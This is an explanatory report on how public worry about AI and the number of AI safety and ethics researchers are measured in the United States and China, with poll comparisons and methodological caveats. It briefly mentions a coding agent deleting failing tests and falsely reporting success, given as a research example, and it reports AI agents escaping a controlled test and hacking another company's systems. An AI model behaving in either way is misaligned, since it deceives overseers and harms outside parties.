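# Public concern about AI ethics and safety, and how many researchers and policymakers work on it in the United States and China

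## What is being measured, and in what units

Many people say they worry about artificial intelligence (AI), but few work on making it safe, and most of those few live in a handful of countries. People usually make this claim to argue for doing more. For example, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an essay from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes work on the gravest AI risks as neglected and urges readers to take it up. Polls support the claim about worry, and Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* collects several from Britain and the United States.

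Each part of the claim could be right, but the parts rest on different evidence. The figures on public worry come from polls, while those on workers and research come from searches of staff lists and databases of papers. The usual conclusion, that governments ought to respond, also involves officials and laws. In all, there are seven quantities to keep separate.

| Quantity | What someone has to find out | Usual unit |
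|---|---|---|
| Concern | How worried people say they are about AI when a survey asks them about it | Per cent of respondents |
| Salience | How high people rank AI among all public issues, especially when nobody has prompted them | Per cent who name it, or its rank |
| Expert belief | How likely AI researchers think various outcomes are | Probability |
| People | How many people work on AI safety or AI ethics | Headcount or working time |
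| Papers | How much research they publish | Number, or share of all AI papers |
| Officials | How many civil servants and legislators work on the subject | Posts, staff or committee seats |
| Policy influence | Whether worry or expertise changes a law, and whose preferences end up in international rules | No standard unit |

Concern is how worried people say they are about AI, and salience is how readily they think of it without being prompted. The two can easily differ, since a voter can tell a pollster that she is very worried about AI and not think of it when she votes. Salience is more useful than concern to a politician deciding what to work on for a year. "How worried are you about AI?" measures concern, because the question itself brings up AI. "What is the most important problem facing the country?" is a better measure of salience, because respondents name AI only if they put it ahead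 of problems such as rent, crime and hospitals. Some polls fall between the two. GZERO Media (2026) reported on one by Public First, a British research firm, that asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their top concerns for the next five years. This is closer to measuring salience than a question about AI alone, though a respondent who picks from a list that includes AI has still been prompted.

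Researchers who fill in surveys about AI's future often give probabilities, which don't measure how worried they are. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% may worry about it more than someone who puts it at 20%. Nobody can convert such figures into the share of adults who tick "very concerned". To find out whether experts worry more than the public, a pollster has to ask both groups the same question.

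### Where safety ends and ethics begins

Counting the people and papers in AI safety and AI ethics requires defining both fields first. AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. For example, a safety researcher might give a coding agent (an AI program that writes and runs software on its own) an impossible task to see whether it deletes the failing tests and reports success. AI ethics is work on fairness, privacy, accountability, labour and other social effects of AI, mostly in systems already in use. In 2018, for instance, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested whether commercial software that classifies faces by gender makes more mistakes with some groups than with others.

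Safety and ethics researchers both study how a model reached an output. Safety researchers call this interpretability and hope to use it to catch a system that is pursuing the wrong goal. In ethics research the usual term is transparency, and the aim is for people turned down by a bank's software to be told why.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, had to draw the line through 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They wrote lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, had a language model throw out papers that matched a word but not the subject, and gave each remaining paper a score:

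score = safety keywords matched ÷ (safety keywords matched + ethics keywords matched)

A paper that scores 1 counts as pure safety, one that scores 0 counts as pure ethics, and anything in between counts as mixed. This gives 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. The total for safety is therefore 2,874 without the mixed papers, 3,483 with them, and 6,442 if "safety" is shorthand for both fields. The score doesn't measure how many keywords a paper contains, so a paper with one safety keyword and no ethics keywords scores the same as one with thirty safety keywords and no ethics keywords.

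People are harder to classify than papers. While 9.5% of the papers were mixed, 18% of the 20,690 authors were, as were 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. This is partly almost automatic, because one stray keyword in one paper can move its author out of a pure group, and authors with more papers have more chances of that happening. Roytburg and Miller concede that a different taxonomy could produce different numbers.

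The two camps also dispute the boundary. Critics on the ethics side argue that worry about speculative catastrophes takes money and attention away from harms that are already happening. The safety side complains that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague for an engineer to build into a system. An advocate who wants safety to look neglected also has a reason to draw the boundary narrowly, while a government that wants to look busy has a reason to draw it broadly. The much-quoted estimate of about 1,100 workers covers only organisations that brand themselves as AI safety groups, so 80,000 Hours suspects it is an undercount. The estimate that safety makes up about 2% of AI research depends just as heavily on what its compilers chose to include.

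### Samples, margins and wording

The first problem with a survey is who answers it. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list covering nearly the whole population. The *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters, defines this as a sample in which each potential participant has a known, non-zero chance of selection from a known list. An opt-in sample consists of people who signed up to an online panel, often for a small reward. The pollster then weights the sample to resemble the population. Answers that a language model generates in place of a person are neither kind of sample, and under the code, researchers should not call such data a poll.

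Researchers can measure the error in each kind of sample by asking questions whose answers are known from official data. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, a study by the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, compared answers on 28 items with benchmarks such as government surveys and vote tallies. The same questionnaire went to 29,937 US adults in June and July 2021, through three probability panels and three opt-in samples. The probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For adults under 30, on a slightly shorter list of items, the errors were 3.6 and 11.2. Much of the opt-in error seems to come from people who click "yes" to everything to collect the reward. In a February 2022 experiment reported in Pew's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 12% of opt-in respondents under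 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

Opt-in polls can still come close to probability polls on what all adults think about a topic, says Courtney Kennedy, who is in charge of methods at Pew Research Center, in the center's *Q&A* on AI and polling. They go wrong on young adults and on rare behaviours and beliefs. An opt-in poll is therefore probably good enough to estimate the share of all adults who worry about AI, but a poor guide to the share of students who expect it to end humanity. Gallup, another US pollster, warns that online panels exclude people without internet access and advises against using them for subjects closely tied to being online, which may well include AI.

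Probability polls also have a weakness, because nobody knows how likely an invited person is to accept. In Brick and Bailey, *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*, Michael Bailey argues that even probability-based polls are not random samples. The Pew test supports his argument on one item. All three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while the opt-in samples came within 3, presumably because people who agree to join a panel are also more likely to vote. If they also follow news about AI more closely than other people do, figures on concern will have a similar bias.

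The margin of error describes one kind of mistake only, the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the usual 95% margin is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* )

A poll of 1,000 respondents with an even split has a margin of sampling error of about 3 percentage points either way. Doubling the sample to 2,000 reduces the margin by only about one point, according to AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), and a subgroup of 200 people within the survey has a margin of 6.9 points. The difference between two separate polls of 1,000 has a larger margin than either poll alone, about 4.4 points, so a four-point gap between two countries, or between this year and last, could be chance. These calculations require known chances of selection, so they don't apply to opt-in samples. Pollsters sometimes publish a "credibility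 interval" for those instead, which looks the same but depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

Weighting corrects a sample that has too many of one group and too few of another. Suppose graduates make up 60% of a sample and 40% of the population, and that half of the graduates and 30% of everyone else say they are worried about AI. The raw result is 42% worried. Counting each graduate as two-thirds of a person and each non-graduate as one and a half lowers the result to 38%. But 1,000 respondents with those weights give only about as much precision as 857 without them. Weighting also works only if the graduates who answered think like the graduates who didn't. For opt-in samples, the pollster has to estimate each person's chance of taking part. The Administration for Children and Families, a US government agency, calls that chance unknowable and warns that estimating it takes "strong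 assumptions" (ACF 2024). Pew weighted all six of its samples in the same way, and the opt-in ones still had twice the error of the others.

Question wording also affects the results, and no formula can express the error it introduces as a margin. People who have no opinion tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, so an agree/disagree item on AI risk will produce more reported worry than an even-handed choice between two views. Brookings notes that more people worry about what AI will do to employment in general than about their own jobs, and a headline about "fear of AI job losses" could refer to either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, found that messages about jobs and children mobilised them most and messages about extinction least. The study measured what spurs people to act, which is not quite the same as what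 they believe, but its results are a reason to be careful with any single figure for "concern about AI". AAPOR expects pollsters to publish the exact wording of their questions, along with any earlier material that might have influenced the answers.

### People, working time and papers

A headcount gives one point to everybody who does any of the work. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time, so two people at half time make one FTE. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international rulebook for research statistics, defines both, and the UNESCO Institute for Statistics' *Researchers (in full-time equivalent) per million inhabitants* (2023) gives the sum:

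FTE = full-time researchers + (hours that part-time researchers spend on research ÷ normal hours of one full-time researcher)

A hypothetical university group has twelve members. Two postdocs work on AI safety full time, four doctoral students spend half their time on it, the professor spends one day in five, and an engineer spends three days in ten. The other four members work on medical scans. In a year the group publishes three papers on safety. Its safety headcount is 8, its full-time equivalent (FTE) figure is 2 + 2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 4.5, and its paper count is 3. All of these are correct. But if the group describes itself only as a medical imaging laboratory, anyone who counts only organisations with "AI safety" in their description will record it as zero.

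Headcounts overstate the effort going into a field when many of the people counted work on it only occasionally. Full-time equivalents (FTEs) measure effort better, but they require records of how people spend their time, which outsiders rarely have. Analysts use papers mainly because they are public and easy to compare across countries. Paper counts miss unpublished work, however, and Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* predicted in 2024 that big technology companies would keep much of what they learn from their largest models private. Estimates of the number of researchers based on papers also depend heavily on how many papers a person needs to qualify. Of the authors Roytburg and Miller found, 78% had only one paper in the collection, so requiring at least two would shrink the count by a factor of four and a half.

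A headcount also depends on which jobs are included. Eurostat (2026), the European Union's statistical office, counts managers, technicians and clerks who directly serve a research project as "R&D personnel", but not canteen or security staff. "Researchers" is a narrower group, while a broader category that includes anyone with a degree or a technical occupation gives much higher numbers. Anyone counting AI safety workers must likewise decide whether to include a charity's office manager. 80,000 Hours compares its estimate of people working on AI risk with the number of staff at the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, but the comparison is fair only if both numbers treat office staff the same way. Official statistics don't help here, because the breakdowns Eurostat lists, such as sector, broad field, region and age, don't include AI safety. Officials are even harder to count, because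 AI may be only one of ten subjects a civil servant covers.

### Why the United States and China

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading AI systems, so these two countries have the most direct influence over how developers build and release them. Both governments also signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries acknowledged that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm.

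The United States and China differ in many ways that affect the measurements. In the United States, competing parties and a free press give worried voters several ways to press for a law. In China a single party decides, and public concern has to reach it in other ways. American pollsters can draw addresses at random from the postal service's list and expect most people to speak their minds. Pollsters in China need another list, work under state supervision, and may be interviewing people who wonder whether a critical answer is wise. International surveys often leave China out, as Public First's 15-country poll did. Paper counts also miss some Chinese work, because all twelve conferences in Roytburg and Miller's collection publish in English and the collection therefore omits articles that Chinese teams publish in Chinese journals.

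The United States and China differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the cause of a difference in public concern. If Americans report more worry than Chinese respondents, the reason could be the press, the economy, the translation of the questionnaire or the make-up of the sample.

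## What Americans say about the risks of AI

About half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI, and that share has hardly changed since 2023, according to Pew Research Center surveys. Pew has asked six times since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results up to the latest survey, conducted on 22–28 June 2026. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

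| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Pew questioned 5,023 adults in 2025 and 3,488 in 2026. If both were simple random samples, the 95% margin on the difference between them would be

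margin ≈ 1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 5,023 + 0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 3,488) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

The move from 50% to 52% could easily be chance, because it is within that margin and weighting makes the real margin wider. The 15-point rise since 2021 is too large to be chance. Pew would have had to survey only about 40 people in 2021 for chance to produce a gap that big.

Pew worded the question differently in 2021. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an article for the website Our World in Data, Roser (2026) notes that the 2021 version opened with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". But concern was still at 38% in 2022 and jumped only in 2023, so the old wording probably explains little of the rise. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a likelier cause, though a yearly survey can't prove it.

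Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. In 2021 the under-30s were the least worried age group, at 31%. Their 8-point rise in the last year is more than chance would produce if each survey included at least roughly 300 people of that age, which is probably true of samples this large. The share of under-30s who are more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% now.

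In a second probability sample, young adults were also the most pessimistic group. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults on 9–13 October 2026, and 65% of those under 30 called AI bad for society, against 53% of those aged 40 and over, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Older people were more concerned in an opt-in poll from the spring. When YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings about AI between 31 March and 2 April, 39% of the under-30s picked "concerned", compared with 53% of people aged 65 and over. The questions differ, but opt-in panels are also least reliable for young adults, so I would be wary of YouGov's age figures.

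### What a middle option does to the answers

Pew found that more than five times as many Americans are "more concerned than excited" about AI as are more excited than concerned. That ratio depends heavily on Pew's middle option, which 37% of respondents chose. Roser compares five surveys, all with probability samples, and singles out two for their middle option, Pew's and one by Gallup and Bentley University. Only 9% of respondents gave the positive answer in those two.

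The effect of offering a middle option is easiest to see by comparing Gallup's survey, which had one, with a very similar Quinnipiac University question that did not. Gallup surveyed 3,270 adults in May 2026, and nearly four in ten said AI does more harm than good, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Another 9% said it does more good, so about half must have chosen neither. Quinnipiac reached 1,397 adults by phone in March and asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives; 55% said harm and 34% said good. Without the middle option, the negative share was about 15 points larger and the positive share about 25 points larger.

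Quinnipiac asked about daily life and Gallup didn't, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a middle option. A better test would offer the middle option to a random half of a single sample. But the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll fits the same pattern. It had people choose between good and bad for society, and 57% said bad and 42% good. The negative share is only 5 points above Pew's, while the positive share is 33 points higher. Many of the people who choose a middle option seem to be mildly favourable to AI, but their answers don't show it. Roser's main conclusion still holds, because the negative share is larger than the positive share in all five surveys.

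Americans are less negative about AI's effects on themselves than about its effects on society. In YouGov's spring poll, 46% expected negative effects on society and 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 49% said AI was bad for them personally and 50% said it was good.

### Jobs, hacking and other worries

In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents said the growth of AI poses a high risk of secure computer systems being hacked. Smaller shares saw a high risk of many jobs being eliminated (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%), economic inequality rising (54%), and human extinction (33%).

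People who call a risk "high" may mean that it is likely or that it would be terrible, so this ranking shows how much each risk alarms them rather than how probable they think it is.

In its spring poll, YouGov used a longer list of fifteen concerns and showed each respondent ten at random. The most common worry was misleading video and audio deepfakes, about which 63% were "very concerned", followed by a decline of human oversight in decision-making (57%), political propaganda (56%) and the erosion of privacy (54%). Fewer were very concerned about the replacement of human jobs (45%) or harmful weapons (44%). YouGov asked separately about the end of the human race, and only 18% were very concerned. Most of the worries on these lists are about things that are already happening or need no great advance in the technology.

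More Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country than worry about their own work. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among people under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. In a YouGov survey, 64% expected AI to reduce the total number of jobs in the country. But among employed respondents, 41% expected fewer jobs in their own industry, and 36% were very or somewhat concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay.

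Some pollsters have also tried to separate concern about people using AI to cause harm from concern about AI causing harm on its own. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 52% of respondents were more concerned about AI in the hands of people who want to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16–18 September, in which most worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people will use them to harm others. In AI safety terms, the public is more afraid of misuse than of loss of control, although a sizable minority is more concerned about autonomous agents.

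### How many Americans fear extinction

Polls on whether AI might wipe out humanity give results from 33% to 73%. Quinnipiac got the highest result when it asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The ABC/Post/Ipsos poll got the lowest. A Public First poll for Politico, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), and a Yahoo/YouGov (2025) survey of 1,770 adults fall in between.

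| Poll | Date | Respondents | Answers that count towards the total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | Adults | "Very" or "somewhat" concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults, online | Likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
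| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens, opt-in | "Very" or "somewhat" concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults, probability sample | "High risk" of human extinction | 33% |

Much of this spread comes from which answers each headline figure counts. Quinnipiac's 73% is made up of 38% who are very concerned and 35% who are somewhat concerned. Public First's 63% is made up of 37% who see a significant risk or think destruction almost certain and 26% who see a moderate risk. The strong answers alone come to 38%, 37% and 33% in the three autumn polls. Although the polls differ in wording, mode and sample, in all three the share of Americans who take the possibility very seriously is roughly a third, perhaps slightly more.

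YouGov's spring poll doesn't fit as well, because only 18% were very concerned. It asked how concerned people were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". A threat that humanity survives would count under Quinnipiac's wording, "potentially threaten", but not under YouGov's "end". YouGov also offered "not sure", and 18% chose it, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Leaving out the unsure raises YouGov's 45% to 55%, which closes 8 to 10 points of the 28-point gap. The rest could be due to YouGov's stronger wording, opt-in panel or earlier date, but we can't tell from these two polls how much each contributed.

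Answers about concern don't show how likely people think extinction is, since someone who puts the chance at 1% can reasonably be very concerned. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were and didn't ask them to estimate the probability, so I think Roser goes too far in restating its result as 73% of Americans believing there is a risk.

Asking about likelihood directly doesn't solve the problem. In October 2025, 53% of YouGov's respondents called it likely that AI would destroy humanity, but about five months later only 45% told the same firm that they were concerned about it. Few people probably have a settled estimate, so they construct an answer from the options in front of them, and "somewhat likely" is easy to choose for a statement they have never thought about. This is more plausible than some Americans expecting AI to destroy humanity and not being concerned. In the same October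 survey, conducted for Yahoo, 61% called it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025). Since 53% and 61% add up to 114%, at least 14% of the sample must have called both outcomes likely. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because a system less intelligent than humans could still do enormous damage, but I doubt that many respondents had this in mind.

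Answers also depend on whether people are comparing AI with other dangers. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to choose the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, 9–16% in each country included robots or AI, while 53–65% included nuclear war. In a March 2026 YouGov question that didn't name AI, 41% of Americans were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. Since AI is a technology, that figure should be at least as high as the 45% who were concerned about AI alone a short time later. The difference is small enough to be chance, but naming AI may also remind people to worry about it.

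YouGov has asked Americans several times, in the same words, how concerned they are that AI could end the human race, so changes in the results can't be due to wording. In 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs reported that the share was down to 36% of 1,110 adults by the end of 2024. YouGov then recorded an increase between March and the middle of 2025, and by spring 2026 the share was back up to 45%.

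### Democrats and Republicans

Democrats are more worried than Republicans in almost every recent poll that reports the two separately, but the size of the gap depends on the question. The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, surveyed a probability sample of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Of those surveyed, 64% said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, a quarter said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The Economist and YouGov polled people about the pace of AI development in May (YouGov, 2026) and about the seriousness of AI's risks on 18–21 September (YouGov, 2026, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*).

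| View | Poll in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | Pew, June | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| AI is moving too fast | Economist/YouGov, May | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| High risk that people can't decide without AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 68% | 55% | 13 |
| High risk of human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AI is bad for society | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 63% | 47% | 16 |
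| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI's risks are very serious | Economist/YouGov, September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Government does too little to regulate AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 80% | 54% | 26 |
| High risk of greater inequality | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 66% | 36% | 30 |

Democrats and Republicans differ most on inequality and regulation, which they would disagree about even without AI. The gap is small on Pew's question, which is about little more than people's general mood. CBS News concludes from its September survey that views of AI don't closely follow partisanship, and in the Public First poll 17% of each party's voters thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Labow finds Democrats and Republicans about equally likely to want the government to prioritise human control over AI and the protection of American workers, and about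 eight in ten adults want each.

The two rows on the pace of AI show a gap of 9 points in May and 22 in September, but they come from different pollsters, with different panels and wordings, so the increase may not reflect a change in opinion. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is better evidence that the parties have moved apart, because it repeats an older question. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

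Some Americans probably say the government is doing too little about AI because they oppose Donald Trump. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and two-thirds of Americans in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll disapprove of how he is handling AI. Among Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement, 80% approve, while other Republicans split 49% to 50%. Still, a majority of Republicans also think the government does too little.

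### Support for rules, and who pays for the poll

Large majorities want AI companies to face more rules. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring developers to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed AI down, and 9% opposed this. YouGov's spring poll asked whether AI should be more or less regulated, without first mentioning safety; 48% said much more and 27% somewhat more. In an ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, two-thirds said the federal government wasn't doing enough.

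Support is lower for proposals to hold the technology back. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, conducted over four days ending on 20 September, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Public First found that 48% supported a pause and 31% opposed one. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, while another 47% wanted them to slow down. Stopping presumably drew less support than Public First's pause because Quinnipiac's respondents could choose slowing down instead. Respondents to the CBS survey wanted incompatible things. They preferred slowing down to stopping, but most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China.

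Opinions are less firm on the questions legislators argue about. When YouGov asked in spring whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, 31% were in favour, 40% were opposed and 30% weren't sure.

Campaign groups also run polls on these subjects, and readers might suspect them of wording questions to produce the majorities they want. The AI Policy Institute, which lobbies for stricter regulation, asked about government testing of new models in its survey of 10–11 June (AIPI 2026). It first told respondents that government experts have been working with companies to test for dangers such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, then presented supporters' arguments. Even if it gave opponents equal space, respondents had just been reminded of bioweapons when they answered.

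The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that half of Americans think serious harm to humanity is very likely if companies develop advanced AI "without proper safeguards". A person who isn't worried at all, because they expect companies to install good safeguards, can also agree with this conditional statement.

I don't think sponsorship explains the majority for regulation, because pollsters with no stake in it find 75% and 86% support, which leaves little room for a campaign group to find much more. Measuring the effect of sponsorship exactly would require a campaign group and an independent pollster to ask the same question at about the same time, and no two of these polls do that. The sponsor clearly influences the choice of question and the information given before it. This matters more when people are asked about an unfamiliar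 proposal, such as testing before release, than when they are asked whether they want more rules in general. Independent pollsters make such choices too. "Independent safety standards" is an attractive phrase, and Quinnipiac mentions slower development as a drawback but not, for example, higher prices or a Chinese lead.

### Did the July incidents raise concern?

In summer 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test in July and hacked into another company's systems. In September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over the danger AI posed to humanity, and executives began calling for slower development. If vivid events change public opinion, these should have changed it. Participants in a discussion at the American magazine The Argument about its polling predicted that opinion could move quickly once a theoretical danger became real.

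Most before-and-after comparisons of this period are invalid because the polls asked different questions. Comparing YouGov's 45% in spring with Quinnipiac's 73% in September would seem to show a surge in fear of extinction. Americans would seem to have grown calmer if the 71% who said "too fast" to the Economist and YouGov in May were compared with AP-NORC's 64% in September.

Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after July. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, 53% did, and the share expecting more good was 34% both times. If the September sample was about as large as March's 1,397, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.7 points. The result is therefore consistent with anything from a fall of nearly 6 points to a rise of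 nearly 2, which makes a large increase in concern unlikely. However, harm in daily life may be the wrong thing to ask about. A rogue agent breaking into a company's servers could make someone more afraid of what AI will do in ten years without changing what they expect in their daily life.

By contrast, the Reuters/Ipsos series shows a slight rise in the share who say AI is having a negative impact on society, from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the series began in March. But with samples of about 1,277 people, a 3-point change could be due to chance. The August poll also came after the July incidents, so the rise is at most weak evidence that September's resignations and warnings had an effect.

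The strongest sign of rising concern comes from YouGov's repeated question about the end of humanity. In spring, 45% of all adults were concerned. In September, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. The September total must be above 45% unless moderates and people without an ideology are much less worried than either group. That would be a real increase, probably concentrated on the left. But the samples are opt-in, and five months of party politics also separate the two polls, so the increase can't all be attributed to the incidents.

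Several of the clearest increases came before July. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in May 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected job losses rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. In June, Pew found for the first time that a majority of under-30s were more concerned than excited about AI.

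## What Chinese respondents say, and whether the answers can be compared

In three large international surveys conducted since late 2024, Chinese respondents were far more positive about AI than Americans. The most quoted figure comes from the market research company Ipsos, which asks whether people agree that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford University publishes the results each year, most recently in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Zilan Qian puts agreement at more than 85% in China and less than 45% in the United States.

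The Chinese number is harder to check than the others. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025, but China doesn't seem to be one of them. According to a footnote in the Stanford report, Ipsos supplied the 2025 data for China, which may not appear in its published reports. The number does fit earlier results. Ipsos reported 78% for China in 2022, and Stanford HAI gives a rise of 9 points since then, which makes 87%.

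*Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), by the public relations firm Edelman, is easier to examine because the firm published the wording of its questions. Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries from 17 to 27 October 2025.

| Survey | Answer | China | United States | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2025 | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | Over 85% | Under 45% | Over 40 |
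| Edelman, October 2025 | Trust AI (6 to 9 on a nine-point scale) | 87% | 32% | 55 |
| Edelman, October 2025 | Reject the growing use of AI | 10% | 49% | 39 |
| Edelman, October 2025 | Embrace the growing use of AI | 54% | 17% | 37 |
| Edelman, October 2025 | Business leaders aren't fully honest with employees about job cuts | 39% | 70% | 31 |
| Edelman, October 2025 | Generative AI will leave "people like me" behind | About 27% | About 53% | 26 |

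Edelman published separate results for each income group on the question about being left behind, so the last row is an average weighted by group size. All of these gaps are too large to be due to chance. The largest, on the trust question, is about twice the smallest, and that question is the easiest for journalists to quote.

Among Chinese respondents, 87% trust AI and 54% embrace its growing use, so at least 33% trust it but don't embrace this growth.

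*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, is the largest of the three surveys. It used online panels to survey more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. How worried the Chinese respondents appear depends on the question. Although 67% were concerned about negative outcomes from AI, only 10% thought that its risks outweigh its benefits, so at least 57% were concerned but did not think that the risks outweigh the benefits. In the same sample, 68% were willing to trust AI and 92% accepted or approved of it.

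### Surveys by Chinese researchers

Few surveys from inside China ask about the risks of AI, and those that do cover narrow groups. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Cognition and Empowerment*, compare two surveys by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institute. CASS interviewed 4,000 adult internet users in July 2019 and 5,000 in July 2023. It chose them by quota in 20 cities to match each city's population.

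Between the two surveys, agreement with "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points out of 100, and agreement with "I am optimistic about AI" fell. More people also felt anxious about not keeping up with technology, especially those over 35 and those without a degree. The scores are average answers on a five-point scale stretched to 100, not percentages of people, so a rise of 10 points means the average answer moved by about half a step.

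The CASS results seem to contradict those of Ipsos and Edelman. Ipsos's Chinese respondents became more positive about AI between 2022 and 2025, and Edelman found that trust in AI rose by 9 points in China between November 2023 and October 2025. But the surveys cover different periods, so optimism could have fallen by 2023 and recovered afterwards. American concern also jumped in Pew's surveys between 2021 and 2023. If worry rose in both countries over those years, comparing only the levels would not show it.

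In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 518 students there and 510 at Tsinghua University. These are China's two most prestigious universities, and the researchers recruited through online forums open only to current students. Of the students surveyed, 80% agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society and 7.5% disagreed. When the researchers asked about the most likely causes of human extinction, misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers) came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. About 17% thought AI could threaten humanity's existence, and 64% did not.

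Those answers are two and a half years old and came before AI agents could do much on their own. The respondents are also an unusual group, many of whom will end up in influential jobs. The answers are useful mainly because the researchers asked the same people about benefits, risks and rules.

### Optimists who want regulation

Support for regulation was the most lopsided result in the student survey. About 85% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 6% disagreed. Since 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, at least 65% must have held that view and also supported regulation, and the two are easy to reconcile.

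Regulation in general was more popular than pausing development. Only 35% of the students supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43% opposed it. Americans also support regulation more than a halt.

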